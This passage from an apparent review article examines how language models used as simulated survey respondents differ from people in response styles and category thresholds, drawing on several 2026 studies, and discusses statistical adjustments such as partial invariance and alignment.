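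Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, tested nine newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered as 50 personas with known trait levels, once when told to be honest and once when told to make the best possible impression. On ordinary rating items, all nine models shifted significantly in the desirable direction on all five traits, for a total of 45 significant shifts. When the models instead compared pairs of statements that were about equally desirable, only four of the 45 shifts were significant.

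Because the experiment told models to impress, it doesn't show how much they flatter their personas without that instruction. But it is a clear case of a bias that appears as a trait difference in an ordinal model. Okada and colleagues scored the honest and the flattering answers with the same thresholds. The persona descriptions were identical in both conditions, so the estimated change in personality came entirely from the instruction.

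### Habits in simulated respondents

Meyer and colleagues gave their models no personas. *Plausible but Not Valid*, an August 2026 audit by Mantas Lukauskas and Viktorija Šarkauskaitė, looks for the same response habits in simulated respondents. The human sample was 263 Lithuanian employees who answered 68 items on work performance, work engagement and attitudes to change in their organisation. The researchers wrote profiles of 100 of them. Each profile gave 11 facts, such as age, position and how relevant recent changes were to the person. Each of 37 models then answered all the items as each of these 100 people. The prompt told the models to use the full scale and not to adjust their answers for social desirability.

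The models used much less of the scale than people did. About 27% of people's answers were in an end category, compared with about 5% of the models' answers. The midpoint accounted for about 21% of people's answers and 38% of the models'. Within one questionnaire, the standard deviation of the answers averaged 1.19 points for a person and 0.79 for a simulated respondent. All 37 models used the ends less and the midpoint more than people did, so averaging over models would not remove this difference.

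The tendency to agree was less consistent across models. The audit measured it on the two questionnaires with reverse-keyed items by averaging the mean ratings of the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, as Meyer and colleagues did. The models agreed more than people by 0.24 human standard deviations on average, but this average is a poor guide to individual models, which ranged from −0.54 for Claude Sonnet 5 to +1.26 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. All six Claude models agreed less than people, and all four models in OpenAI's GPT-5 series agreed more.

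The models' average answer was also 0.49 points lower than people's. A tendency to agree cannot explain this gap, because it raises answers, so correcting for it would make the gap larger. Avoiding the ends of the scale could explain part of the gap if people's answers were mostly above the midpoint. The models may also have underestimated how engaged these employees were.

#### Factor agreement by chance

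The audit also tested whether the models' factors resembled people's more than expected by chance, using Tucker's congruence coefficient, where .85 conventionally counts as fair similarity. For each model, the researchers shuffled the item labels on its loadings 500 times and recalculated the coefficient to see how much agreement remained when the items no longer corresponded.

| Questionnaire | Average congruence | Average after shuffling | Models above chance |
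|---|---|---|---|
| Work performance | .83 | .37 | 30 of 30 with a usable solution |
| Work engagement | .86 | .76 | 27 of 37 |
| Engagement with change | .80 | .71 | 20 of 37 |
| Attitudes to change | .77 | .73 | 16 of 37 |

The coefficient can be high after shuffling because it mainly reflects whether the loadings have the same sign and roughly similar sizes. If people's loadings are .8, .7 and .6 and a model's are .6, .8 and .7, the coefficient is .98, even though the order of the items differs. Anything that makes all items correlate positively can produce a high coefficient, including a response style that differs between respondents. On the work engagement questionnaire, which had the highest average congruence, ten models did no better than chance.

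#### Why forward and reverse items correlate differently

In the audit, forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items correlated negatively for all 31 models checked (−.52 on average), as they should if answers follow the trait. Meyer and colleagues found positive correlations. The results are compatible because the two studies define respondents differently. Meyer and colleagues treated each model as one respondent, so differences between models' response habits could dominate the correlation. The audit treated each persona as a respondent and calculated the correlation within each model. The personas differ in the trait because of their profiles, while the model's response habit is much the same for all of them.

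A model can be biased even when the correlation is negative, because a response style that all its personas share shifts the averages but not the correlations. A researcher who replaces survey respondents with personas from one model could therefore see the expected correlations and still get the wrong mean.

### Too few extreme answers without a habit

The lack of extreme answers is the most consistent finding in the audit, but it may have a cause other than different thresholds. Suppose that among people with a certain profile, 10% tick 1, 20% tick 2, 30% tick 3, 25% tick 4 and 15% tick 5. Their average is 3.15, and the most common answer is 3. A model that estimates these percentages exactly and gives its best guess for each person will tick 3 every time, so it will never use the end categories even though it has no bias against them.

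The follow-up to the audit, *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026), provides evidence that this happens. It tested 14 "decision models", which return a probability for every category instead of writing an answer. For each item, it compared the models' distribution of answers with people's, using a divergence measure that runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). Averaging the probabilities over respondents gave a divergence between 0.04 and 0.16. Turning each set of probabilities into a single answer, by rounding the average rating it implies, raised the divergence to between 0.22 and 0.41. The models' probabilities for the end categories were thus more realistic than their single answers suggested.

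They also fitted a regression to the answers of 163 real employees and used it to predict answers from the profiles. A regression has no response style, yet its rounded answers diverged from people's by 0.36, more than the median text-generating model's did (0.25). Because the profiles contained so little information about how a person would answer, the regression's probabilities were only 1.0% better than forecasts that ignored the profile, and its best guesses hardly varied.

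In the original audit, GPT-5.4-mini answered 2 to the item "I don't like changes" in 552 of 560 attempts across the personas. Its average of 1.99 was close to the 2.07 of the 30 people in this part of the study, but nearly all the variation between people was missing. Most other models varied their answers more, but mainly according to how relevant the profile said the changes were. This relevance correlated −.72 with the models' answers and only −.14 with people's. The models relied too heavily on one fact about the person, which is an error in judging the trait rather than in using the scale.

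Models also avoid the ends of the scale when they can see what they are rating, so best guesses from thin profiles cannot be the whole explanation. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026), models scored patients' drawings from a clinical test and gave the highest and lowest scores too rarely in two separate groups of patients. The paper suggests, but does not test, that models acquire human raters' aversion to extreme ratings when developers train them on those raters' preferences. Models could also score cautiously because they are uncertain about a drawing.

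Thresholds that discourage extreme answers pull a group's average towards the midpoint. Accurate best guesses vary too little, but they leave the average roughly right because rounding errors on different items partly cancel. The audit's 0.49-point gap is larger than expected from rounding alone, so the models must also have used the scale differently or misjudged the employees.

A model's habits can also depend on how researchers obtain its answers. GPT-6 Luna agreed more than people did by 0.53 human standard deviations when used as an ordinary text-generating model and by 1.48 when used as a decision model. The two versions received differently worded prompts and may not be the same underlying model, so the cause is uncertain. But a researcher who used the text-generating version's figure to correct the decision version's answers would have removed only about a third of the bias.

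## Different category thresholds as the explanation

Correcting for a response style makes sense only if the model has the same habit on other items. A second explanation, which doesn't imply such a habit, is that the model attaches a different level of the trait than people do to a particular label on a particular item. For example, someone who has never tried to install software might answer "not at all" when asked whether they can, while a model answering for the same person chooses "not really". That difference would reveal little about how the model uses "strongly disagree" in a personality questionnaire.

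*Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) summarises a well-known account by Tourangeau and colleagues, in which a respondent understands the question, retrieves relevant information, forms a judgement and then maps that judgement to a category. Label wording matters at the last step, where a model could choose a different category from a human even if it is right about how skilled the persona is.

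The two explanations overlap because a response style also moves thresholds. The difference between a model's threshold and people's at boundary k of item i has three parts:

τᵢₖ(model) − τᵢₖ(human) = a + sₖ + dᵢₖ

Here a is a shift at every boundary of every item, for example from a habit of agreeing. The term sₖ is a shift at boundary k on all items, for example from avoiding the end categories. The term dᵢₖ is the shift that remains at boundary k of item i. A response style affects a and sₖ, and should reappear on other questionnaires. A threshold specific to one item and label affects dᵢₖ.

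Most questionnaires use the same labels throughout, which makes the two explanations harder to separate. If a model treats "not at all" as stronger than people do, its first boundary moves on every item. This changes sₖ in the same way as a tendency to avoid the lowest category.

Human groups can differ in both ways at once. *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales* (2026) estimated thresholds for Black and White respondents on four items about child-rearing, each with a single threshold. Black respondents' thresholds were lower by 0.30, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.54. These differences average 0.46, and each is within 0.16 of that average, so most of the difference was common to the four items.

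### A Korean survey of digital skills

*Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (Song and Hong, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on a language model's thresholds. The study used 14 items from a South Korean national survey, seven about personal computers (PCs) and seven about mobile devices. Each item asks whether the respondent can do something without help, such as sending files or removing malware. The four response labels translate as "not at all", "not really", "somewhat" and "very much".

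The human sample was 6,245 adults. Song and Hong drew 1,300 personas with the same mix of age, education, region and sex. They had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, answer each item in a separate request. In the prompt, they instructed the model to rely on the persona's life and experience, avoid stereotypes, and choose the closest category even if it had too little information.

They analysed the answers with a rating scale model from the Rasch family:

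log(Pₖ/Pₖ₋₁) = η − δᵢ − τₖ

Pₖ is the probability of category k, η is the respondent's skill, δᵢ is the item's difficulty and τₖ is a threshold that all items share. Skill, difficulty and thresholds are measured in logits, and one more logit of skill multiplies the odds of choosing the higher of two adjacent categories by about 2.7. Each threshold is the point, relative to the item's difficulty, where two adjacent categories are equally likely. Unlike the thresholds of the ordinal factor model, these can be out of order, in which case at least one category is never the most likely answer.

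| | PC, people | PC, model | Mobile, people | Mobile, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in the lowest category | 21.5% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 0.3% |
| Lowest category on all seven items | 14.2% | 0% | 6.5% | 0% |
| Highest category on all seven items | 10.7% | 11.2% | 10.8% | 4.4% |
| Cronbach's alpha | .965 | .944 | .938 | .937 |
| Thresholds, estimated separately | −3.59, 0.04, 3.55 | No stable solution | −2.25, −0.72, 2.97 | −14.7, 3.8, 10.9 |

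Alpha stayed near .94 although almost no responses remained in the lowest category. Alpha depends on the ratio of the summed item variances to the total-score variance, and this ratio hardly changed because both fell by similar proportions. On the PC items, the item variances fell to 45% of the human figure and the total-score variance to 41%. On the mobile items, both fell to 51%.

A researcher developing this questionnaire from the model's answers would probably have merged the two lowest categories. When Song and Hong merged them in the human data, the share of people at the very bottom of the PC scale rose from 13.7% to 25.8% (unweighted), so the questionnaire could no longer distinguish among many people with low skills.

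#### Why the −14.7 is not a measurement

The difference between the human first threshold of −2.25 and the model's −14.7 means very little. Only 27 of the model's 9,100 mobile answers were in the lowest category, and two items had none, so the data barely determine where the model's first threshold is. The three thresholds also have to add up to zero, so a very low first threshold pushes up the other two.

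The distance between the second and third thresholds, which is 7.1 logits for the model and 3.7 for people, avoids this problem. But the size of a logit depends on how random the answers are. If answers follow skill more closely, the same difference in skill covers more logits. The model's answers were much less random than people's, so the wider spacing doesn't show that "somewhat" covers a wider range of skill for the model.

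Two results support this reading. When Song and Hong scored the model's answers with the human item parameters, infit was between 0.45 and 0.68 on 12 of the 14 items. Infit compares how far the answers deviate from their expected values with the deviation that the rating scale model predicts. It should be about 1, and values below 0.70 mean that the answers are too predictable. Song and Hong also generated answers for 200 personas three times, and the variance between repeats was only 38% of the expected variance for PCs and 34% for mobile devices.

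#### Changes to the prompt

Song and Hong preregistered three attempts to restore the missing low answers. Removing the instruction to avoid stereotypes left the lowest category at 0.2% of PC answers and 0.3% of mobile answers. When the categories were listed in reverse order, its share was still only 0.4% and 0.3%, so a preference for options late in the list is probably not the cause. But each number kept its label, so the result doesn't show whether the model avoids the number 1, the words "not at all" or the bottom of any scale.

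The third attempt added facts to the persona about the internet use and devices of a real respondent with the same demographics. The lowest category's share of responses rose to about 1.3% on both sets of items, still less than a tenth of the human rate. No persona chose the lowest category on all seven items.

### Personas who had not been online for a month

The added facts made a more direct comparison possible. The text for 25 personas stated that the person had not used the internet in the past month, and 374 people in the survey had reported the same. The table shows how both groups answered:

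| Group | Not at all | Not really | Somewhat | Very much | "Not at all" on all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC, people | 78.0% | 12.6% | 7.1% | 2.3% | 69.3% |
| PC, personas | 16.6% | 74.9% | 5.7% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Mobile, people | 69.3% | 12.0% | 15.0% | 3.7% | 54.8% |
| Mobile, personas | 20.6% | 73.1% | 4.0% | 2.3% | 0% |

On the PC items, 91% of people's answers and 92% of the model's were in the two negative categories. The model put these personas on the same side of the scale as people put themselves, but usually chose the milder label. Song and Hong conclude that the model treated an absence of use as "not really" instead of "not at all". This is the clearest sign so far that people and the model have different thresholds for a particular label.

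The comparison is still small, and Song and Hong did not plan it in advance or match the two groups on other characteristics. The persona text listed the devices in the home, so the model had to infer that there was no computer, and the text did not directly describe skill. People know whether they can install software, but the model had to guess from the fact that the persona had not used the internet for a month. That guess could be wrong, because a retired office worker who has stopped using the internet might well remember how to write a document.

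In the human parameters, the second category of the PC scale, "not really", is 3.6 logits wide. If a respondent's skill is 2.1 logits below the difficulty of the average item, the human thresholds imply about 18% "not at all", 71% "not really" and 10% "somewhat", which is close to what the model answered. So different thresholds aren't needed to explain the PC result if the model took these personas to have a little skill instead of none.

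A different level of skill cannot by itself explain the mobile result. The second category there is only 1.5 logits wide, and under the human parameters, its probability never exceeds about 52% on any item, whatever the respondent's skill. The model chose it 73% of the time. Either the category is wider for the model, or the model's answers are less random than people's, as the infit values indicate.

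### What the 2.42-logit gap contains

Song and Hong compared average skill on a human-calibrated scale. They estimated difficulties and thresholds from people's answers and held these fixed when scoring the personas. On PC skills, the personas averaged 2.72 logits and people averaged 0.31, a gap of 2.42 before rounding. On mobile skills, the gap was 0.85 logits.

This scoring assumes that the model uses the human thresholds. If the model answers "not really" at a lower level of skill than people do, the difference in thresholds counts as extra skill.

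People aged 60 or over with at most primary education had an average total of 7.48 on the seven PC items, where the minimum is 7. The matching personas averaged 14.63, and someone who answers "not really" to every item scores 14. The model may have estimated these people's skill much as they do themselves but chosen the next label up, or it may have overestimated their skill, and both would produce the same totals.

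This one label can explain less than half of each gap, according to a rough calculation from the published parameters. On the human-calibrated scale, a total of 7 corresponds to about −6.5 logits and a total of 14 to about −1.8. Suppose people changed every "not at all" on the PC items to "not really" and nothing else. The 14% who chose the lowest category throughout would raise the average by about 0.7 logits, and the remaining "not at all" answers would add about 0.3. Together, these changes account for about 1 logit of the 2.42-logit gap. On the mobile items, the same change accounts for about 0.4 of the 0.85-logit gap. The rest of each gap must come from a difference in the skill that the model attributes to the personas, or from the other thresholds.

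Even if the personas had the higher skill levels, the model used the lowest category too rarely. Song and Hong simulated respondents with the personas' average and spread of skill but human thresholds. The lowest category received 1.8% of the simulated PC answers and 3.9% of the mobile ones, about ten times its share of the model's answers.

The gap also depends on the item. Song and Hong kept the human thresholds but re-estimated the item difficulties from the model's answers. Compared with the other PC items, removing malware was 1.8 logits harder for the model than for people, and connecting to the internet was 0.75 logits easier. Measured on a single item, the gap of 2.42 would be roughly 0.7 for malware and 3.2 for the internet. A response style that moves the thresholds of all items equally cannot produce this difference. But each shift applies to a whole item rather than to one label,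 so the malware shift may simply reflect an assumption about how hard malware is to remove.

The missing low answers could still reflect a response style. All 37 models in *Plausible but Not Valid* underused the end categories on quite different questionnaires. The PC results fit a general avoidance of both ends less well, since the model gave the highest answer to all seven items as often as people did. But a group with higher estimated skill should give more top answers than people, so the model may have avoided the top category too. All 14 items are keyed in the same direction, so researchers cannot measure a habit of agreeing by comparing answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items.

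### Nine models rating the same comments

When people and models rate the same object, uncertainty about the persona's trait is no longer a problem. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, did this with social media comments from a large collection on hate speech. A comment is equally hateful whoever reads it, so a systematic difference in ratings comes from the raters. Their results don't show how a model answers questions about itself or a persona, because rating a text is not self-report.

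Raters answer ten items about each comment, such as whether it is insulting or calls for violence. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B, rated the comments. Sachdeva and Boudol extended the Rasch model with two terms:

log(Pₖ/Pₖ₋₁) = η − δᵢ − αⱼ − τₖ − μᵢⱼ

Here η is how hateful the comment is, and αⱼ is the severity of rater j, meaning how much hatefulness it takes before that rater chooses a more hateful category on any item. μᵢⱼ is an extra shift for one rater on one item. The hatefulness of the comments and the difficulty of the items were fixed at values estimated from human ratings, so severity measures something like a response style, and μᵢⱼ measures what is specific to an item.

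All nine models had lower severity than the median human rater, so they chose the more hateful categories more readily. Across 33 models, the more capable ones tended to be more severe (r = .52). Of the 90 combinations of model and item, 30 had a significant shift beyond the model's general severity. All the models were more willing to call a comment hate speech than their general severity would predict, but they were generally more reluctant to call one dehumanising, violent or genocidal.

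Two comments illustrate the shift. One told an immigrant to learn the language, and about 65% of people but only 22% of the models called it dehumanising. The other described violence against disabled people. About 88% of both groups called it violent, but 75% of people and 11% of the models considered it genocidal. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that models take the severe items more literally, which would mean that people and models interpret the question differently before they apply any label.

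The models' thresholds were also out of order on some items. Among the five items with the same labels, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", the thresholds were in order for humiliation, had one reversal for insult, and had no clear order for dehumanisation, violence and genocide. A response style that is the same for every item cannot explain this pattern. However, the pattern is weak evidence that models differ from people, because the collection's creators had already reduced the last three items to two categories to make the human scale work better. People and models alike have little use for the middle categories on a question such as whether a comment calls for mass killing.

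Despite these differences, the models and humans ranked the comments in much the same order. Scores on a scale built only from the models' ratings had a rank correlation of .916 with scores on the human scale. Severity does not affect this correlation because it applies the same shift to every comment.

The general shift was not entirely stable. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the questions, four of the nine models became significantly more severe. For GPT-OSS 120B, the model that Song and Hong used, the odds of choosing the more hateful of two categories fell by almost half. A style measured with one question order may therefore not carry over even to the same items in a different order.

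### Evidence on the labels themselves

If thresholds depend on labels, models should respond to the words as well as to their position. In *Measuring the Machine*, Rebecca Johnson (2026) found that the wording mattered for two Google models from 2022, LaMDA and PaLM. She examined the probabilities they gave to answers on the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values. The models gave higher probabilities to "somewhat important" than to "moderately important", although the two mean nearly the same. In some cases they gave almost no probability to labels containing "rather", whatever the question. The original survey uses "rather important" as its second category, so a model that behaved this way would rarely choose a category that people use.

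This preference doesn't fully fit either explanation. It carries over to other items, as a style does, but only where the word appears. Johnson also found that removing an unpopular option could change the balance between the remaining ones. In her example, removing "not at all important" lowers "very important" from 84% to 75% and raises "not very important" from 7% to 15%. So the boundary between two labels can depend on which other labels are listed. These models are old, and newer ones may have different preferences.

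The best evidence for current models concerns words for probability. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to turn 11 expressions into numbers from 0 to 100, and compared the results with an earlier synthesis of 20 human studies. The models put the words in the same order as people and gave nearly the same values to "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". But they gave "possible" an average of 51, compared with 37 for people, and also rated "unlikely" and "likely" somewhat higher than people did.

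Models and people can therefore put labels in the same order but space them differently. A model and a person who both answer "possible" may mean quite different probabilities, although people also disagree among themselves about this word. The agreement on "impossible" and "certain" makes it less likely that misunderstanding extreme labels is why models avoid the end categories. This is only indirect evidence, since the study did not include "not at all" and asked the models to interpret words rather than choose them.

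Petridis and colleagues also tested the opposite direction. They gave each model a number, asked for a matching word, and then asked in a new conversation what number the word stood for. GPT-5.5's answers were within 4.5 points of the original number on average. Mistral-7B's were off by 27 points, which was indistinguishable from chance. It makes little sense to speak of thresholds for a model like that, because it doesn't match words to judgements consistently in either direction.

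Smaller changes to the answer options also matter. *Psychometric Item Validation Using Virtual Respondents with Trait-Response Mediators* (2025) changed "Not Like Me" to "Not Like Them" for its simulated respondents because this gave better results. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026), models scored texts, and changing only the range of the scale moved 18.2% of the texts to a different category (21.5% on ordinal scales and 14.9% on continuous ones).

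#### When a model's thresholds hardly differ between items

A 2025 result from Evelyn Johnson and colleagues seems to contradict the idea of item-specific thresholds. Song and Hong report that Johnson's team placed a language model's answers to new items on a scale based on 40 human-calibrated items about social and emotional skills. The new items had nearly identical thresholds. Their discrimination (the counterpart of the loading) was far above the human values. The model apparently switched abruptly from one label to the next at almost the same trait level on every item.

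This looks like a general rule for turning a trait level into a label, one that depends little on the item's content. But the difference between the model's thresholds and people's can vary by item. Suppose people start to answer "often" at trait levels of −1, 0 and 1 on three items because the behaviours differ in how common they are. A model that switches at 0 on all three has a threshold that is one unit too high on the first item, correct on the second and one unit too low on the third. In the Korean study, by contrast, item difficulty varied more for the model than for people. With human thresholds fixed, the PC items' difficulties spanned 4.05 logits for the model and 1.86 for people, mainly because of the malware item.

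### How to separate the two explanations

An experiment would have to change the labels and the items separately. None of Song and Hong's prompt changes altered the wording of the labels. The table shows what each explanation predicts for a model that rarely answers "not at all" on the digital skills items:

| Change | If the model avoids the bottom of any scale | If the model reads "not at all" as stronger than people do |
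|---|---|---|
| Add a category below "not at all" | The model uses "not at all" more and avoids the new category | The model still rarely uses "not at all" |
| Keep four categories, but reword the lowest one more mildly | The model still avoids the lowest category | The model uses the lowest category more |
| Give unrelated items with different labels | The model avoids the lowest category there too | The model may use the lowest category as people do |

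People would need to answer the same versions as the model, because new labels change people's answers too. The relevant result is the difference between how far the model's thresholds move and how far people's do. *QSTN* (2025) describes software that already automates some related changes, such as reversing the options and adding or removing a middle category.

Researchers can also use the unrelated items to estimate the size of each part. Suppose the model's first threshold is 1 logit below people's on a broad set of unrelated items and 3 logits below on the digital skills items. Response style then explains 1 logit, and the other 2 are specific to the digital items or their labels. If the difference is 3 logits on both sets, response style is enough to explain it. Researchers would have to estimate thresholds for each item separately to find out whether the specific part comes from single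 items. Sachdeva and Boudol's extra term moves all of an item's thresholds together, so it cannot detect a shift at one label.

This works only if the trait is known. One solution is to have people and the model rate individuals from the same descriptions, as they rated the same comments. A description might say that a woman has never used a computer and asks her son to send her emails. The descriptions should cover the whole range of skill, including the very bottom, and state the relevant facts outright. Enough of them must also be near each boundary to produce answers on both sides. In the Korean study, the model chose the lowest category in only 16 of 9,100 PC answers, too few to locate a threshold for even one item.

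## Statistical adjustments and what each assumes

Researchers who have only the answers to one questionnaire can't experiment with its labels, so they try to correct the comparison statistically. Most corrections aim to estimate the difference in the trait between people and models. Calibration on human answers instead aims to make a model's output predict how people would answer, and it can succeed even if nobody knows how much of the trait the model has.

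### Three items and four possible trait gaps

Suppose a questionnaire has three items, each with a loading of 1 for both people and a language model. The model's average answer is 0.2 points above people's on the first two items and 1.1 points above on the third, so the raw gap is 0.5. A trait difference alone would produce the same gap on every item, so scalar invariance fails. To estimate the trait gap anyway, the researcher has to assume something about the biases:

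| Assumption | Trait gap | Bias of items 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Items 1 and 2 are unbiased | 0.2 | 0, 0, 0.9 |
| Item 3 is unbiased | 1.1 | −0.9, −0.9, 0 |
| The biases average zero | 0.5 | −0.3, −0.3, 0.6 |
| The trait gap is zero | 0 | 0.2, 0.2, 1.1 |

Every row reproduces the data exactly, because each item's gap is the trait gap plus the item's bias.

Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, trace this to the ambiguity described earlier, in which a trait difference and a matching shift in every item predict the same answers. The data still determine how the items' biases differ from each other, as *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) also explains. In every row of the table, item 3's bias is 0.9 higher than item 1's. To estimate the biases themselves, the researcher needs an anchor, an item they treat as unbiased.

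### Partial invariance

Partial invariance goes back to Barbara Byrne and colleagues in 1989. To establish it, the researcher starts with the scalar model, frees the equality constraint that worsens the fit most, and repeats until the fit is acceptable. The items that remain constrained are the anchors. *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making* (2020), a survey of views on who should decide the EU budget, is a typical case. Metric and scalar invariance failed, so the researchers freed one item's loading and intercept, which lowered the RMSEA from .040 to .033. They then compared trait means across the experimental conditions.

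In the three-item example, this procedure would free item 3 and give a trait gap of 0.2, which is correct if items 1 and 2 are unbiased. *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales* reports a simulation in which thresholds differed between the groups on some items and four unbiased items served as anchors. The partial invariance model recovered the true trait difference even with substantial bias and moderate noise, whereas the full scalar invariance model did worse as the noise increased. The simulated anchors were unbiased by design, but researchers using real data have to assume that theirs are.

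Nobody has such a list for language models. The usual substitute is to trust the items that agree with each other, but this selects the wrong items if most of them share a bias. Shared biases in language models can be much larger than the 0.2 points in the last row of the table. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* cites an agreement bias of up to 1.5 scale points on a Big Five test.

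The choice of anchor also affects estimates in real data. In the Korean survey of digital skills, using the internet item as the only anchor would make the estimated gap in PC skills several times larger than using the malware item would.

Researchers often use the same answers to choose the anchors and to estimate the trait gap. Wallin and Huang point out that the usual confidence intervals ignore this choice and so are generally unreliable. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* constructs intervals without a list of anchors by assuming that the true biases are the ones with the smallest sum of absolute values. With equal loadings, the trait gap is then the median of the item gaps, which is 0.2 in the example. This median is correct if more than half of the items are unbiased, but not if more than half share a bias.

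### Alignment

Freeing constraints one at a time is impractical with dozens of groups. In *IRT studies of many groups*, Muthén and Asparouhov (2014) describe their alternative, alignment. The researcher first fits the configural model, in which every group has its own loadings and intercepts and a trait mean of zero. An algorithm then searches for the group means and variances that make the loadings and intercepts most similar across groups. This second step doesn't affect the fit, because it only changes how much of each group difference is attributed to the trait and how much to the items.

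The result depends on how the algorithm adds up the remaining differences. For a difference x between two groups, Muthén and Asparouhov use the cost

f(x) = √√(x² + ε)

where ε is a very small constant. The cost rises steeply at first and then flattens, so one large difference is cheaper than several medium ones. In the three-item example, ignoring ε, a trait gap of 0.2 leaves one difference of 0.9 and costs 0.95. A trait gap of 0.5 costs 1.87 and one of 1.1 costs 1.90, so alignment chooses 0.2.

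If the penalty is the square of the difference, the trait gap with the smallest penalty is 0.5, the same as the raw gap. Yang and Ma used squared differences in their analysis of trust in scientists because the index they used to judge the alignment works best with them. With equal loadings, this method returns the differences between raw averages. It may therefore explain part of the .995 correlation between their raw and aligned country scores, which would make that correlation weaker evidence for trusting raw averages. A Bayesian version of approximate invariance, in which biases come from a normal distribution centred on zero, has much the same effect and would also estimate a trait gap of about 0.5 in the example.

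Muthén and Asparouhov suggest that the results are trustworthy if no more than about 25% of the loadings and thresholds still differ after alignment. On a 17-item civics test that students in 14 countries took in two different years, 22% still differed. But this percentage is calculated from the alignment solution it is supposed to check. It doesn't include a bias that all items share, because alignment attributes that bias to the trait.

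Muthén and Asparouhov acknowledge that when most items have the same bias, alignment treats those items as unbiased and the rest as biased. *Accounting for Measurement Bias* (2025) adds that alignment's estimates approach the true values as samples grow only if a further assumption holds.

Adding more language models as separate groups would not help if they share the bias. If 20 models all score 0.9 points too high on item 3, their intercepts agree and only the human sample's differs. Alignment can show that people and models differ on this item relative to the others, but the result still depends on an assumption about which items are unbiased.

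### Freeing some thresholds

In an ordinal model, researchers can free individual thresholds instead of a whole item. This suits a language model that avoids the end categories, because its first and last thresholds differ from people's while the middle ones may be the same.

In the earlier example, people's thresholds are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and the underlying response equals the trait. A model that avoids the ends of the scale has thresholds of −2.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 2.5, and its simulated respondents have the same trait distribution as people. The researcher lets the outer two thresholds differ between groups and keeps the middle two equal. In the model's answers, 69.1% of respondents are above the second threshold and 30.9% are above the third. The only normal distribution that gives these shares with thresholds at −0.5 and 0.5 has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the researcher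 recovers the true trait distribution.

The same analysis fails for the first model in the earlier threshold example, whose thresholds were −2.5, −1.5, 0 and 2. Of its simulated respondents, 93.3% are above the second threshold and 50% are above the third. If the researcher assumes that these two thresholds are at −0.5 and 0.5, the estimated trait mean is 0.5 and the estimated standard deviation is 0.67, whereas the true values are 0 and 1. The fit to this item is perfect in both cases, so the researcher can't detect the error from it.

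The evidence from language models supports letting the outer thresholds differ between people and models, because all 37 models in *Plausible but Not Valid* used the end categories less than people did. The evidence gives less support for keeping the middle thresholds equal, because some of those models agreed much more than people did and others agreed less, and a tendency to agree shifts every threshold.

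#### Empty categories and answers that hardly vary

Often the ordinal model can't produce usable estimates. The software searches for the thresholds that make the observed answers most probable. If no simulated respondent chooses 1, any finite first threshold still gives that answer some probability, so lowering the threshold always improves the fit slightly, and the best value is minus infinity. The software either reaches its iteration limit or stops at an arbitrary extreme value.

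Song and Hong had this problem on both sets of items. The language model never used the lowest category on three of the seven PC items. The four-category analysis had not converged after 2,000 steps, even though their rating scale model uses one set of thresholds for all seven items and so needs less data than a model with separate thresholds for each. On the mobile items, the software stopped at the extreme first threshold already discussed.

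Low variance causes a separate problem, because the ordinal model estimates loadings from correlations. Suppose that on each of two items, 294 of 300 simulated respondents answer 4 and six answer 3. If the same six respondents answer 3 on both items, the correlation between the raw answers is 1. If a different six answer 3 on each item, it is −.02. The loadings then depend on a handful of answers, and a new run of the language model could change them completely.

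*Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) simulated respondents to the European Social Survey. In one of its main conditions, the standard deviation of the model's answers was only 0.57 to 0.61 times that of people's answers. When the researchers repeated the simulation, 95% of the variance within countries was random variation between runs, so hardly any of it reflected stable differences between personas that a factor could describe.

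Linear models avoid the problem of empty categories because they have no thresholds, but they can still produce inadmissible estimates, which are values the statistical model does not allow. This happened with the residual invariance model in the climate study in *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales*.

#### What merging categories changes

The standard remedy for an almost empty response category is to merge it with its neighbour. After Song and Hong merged "not at all" with "not really" in the language model's answers, the analysis converged and no item showed serious misfit. But for the language model, removing malware was 5.6 logits harder than the average PC item and 8.7 logits harder than the average mobile item. These distances are three to four times the entire range of item difficulties among people, so the language model's parameters were still unlike people's even though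 the analysis converged.

To compare the groups, a researcher has to merge the same categories for people. After this merging, person separation, the ratio of the spread in skill to the measurement error, fell from 3.31 to 2.26 on the PC items and from 2.59 to 2.22 on the mobile items.

Merging "not at all" into "not really" also changes the gap between the averages. On the PC items, 21.5% of people's answers but only 0.2% of the model's were "not at all", so merging raises people's average by 0.215 points per item and the model's by 0.002. The gap shrinks by about 0.21 points per item, or 1.5 points on the total score, although the skill being measured has not changed. Merging also removes the boundary between these two answers, which is where people and the model differed most.

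A Bayesian analysis can keep the empty category by giving the thresholds a prior that makes extreme values unlikely. The estimates then converge, but those for the empty category come mainly from the prior. If the prior is centred on people's thresholds, the analysis largely assumes that the model uses this category as people do.

### A separate factor for response style

If a habit affects every item, researchers can add it to the factor model instead of looking for unbiased items. In the usual version for agreement, each answer before flipping is

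x = ν + λη + s + ε

where s is the respondent's habit of agreeing. The principle is the same as in Meyer and colleagues' comparison of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, but the loadings can differ between items.

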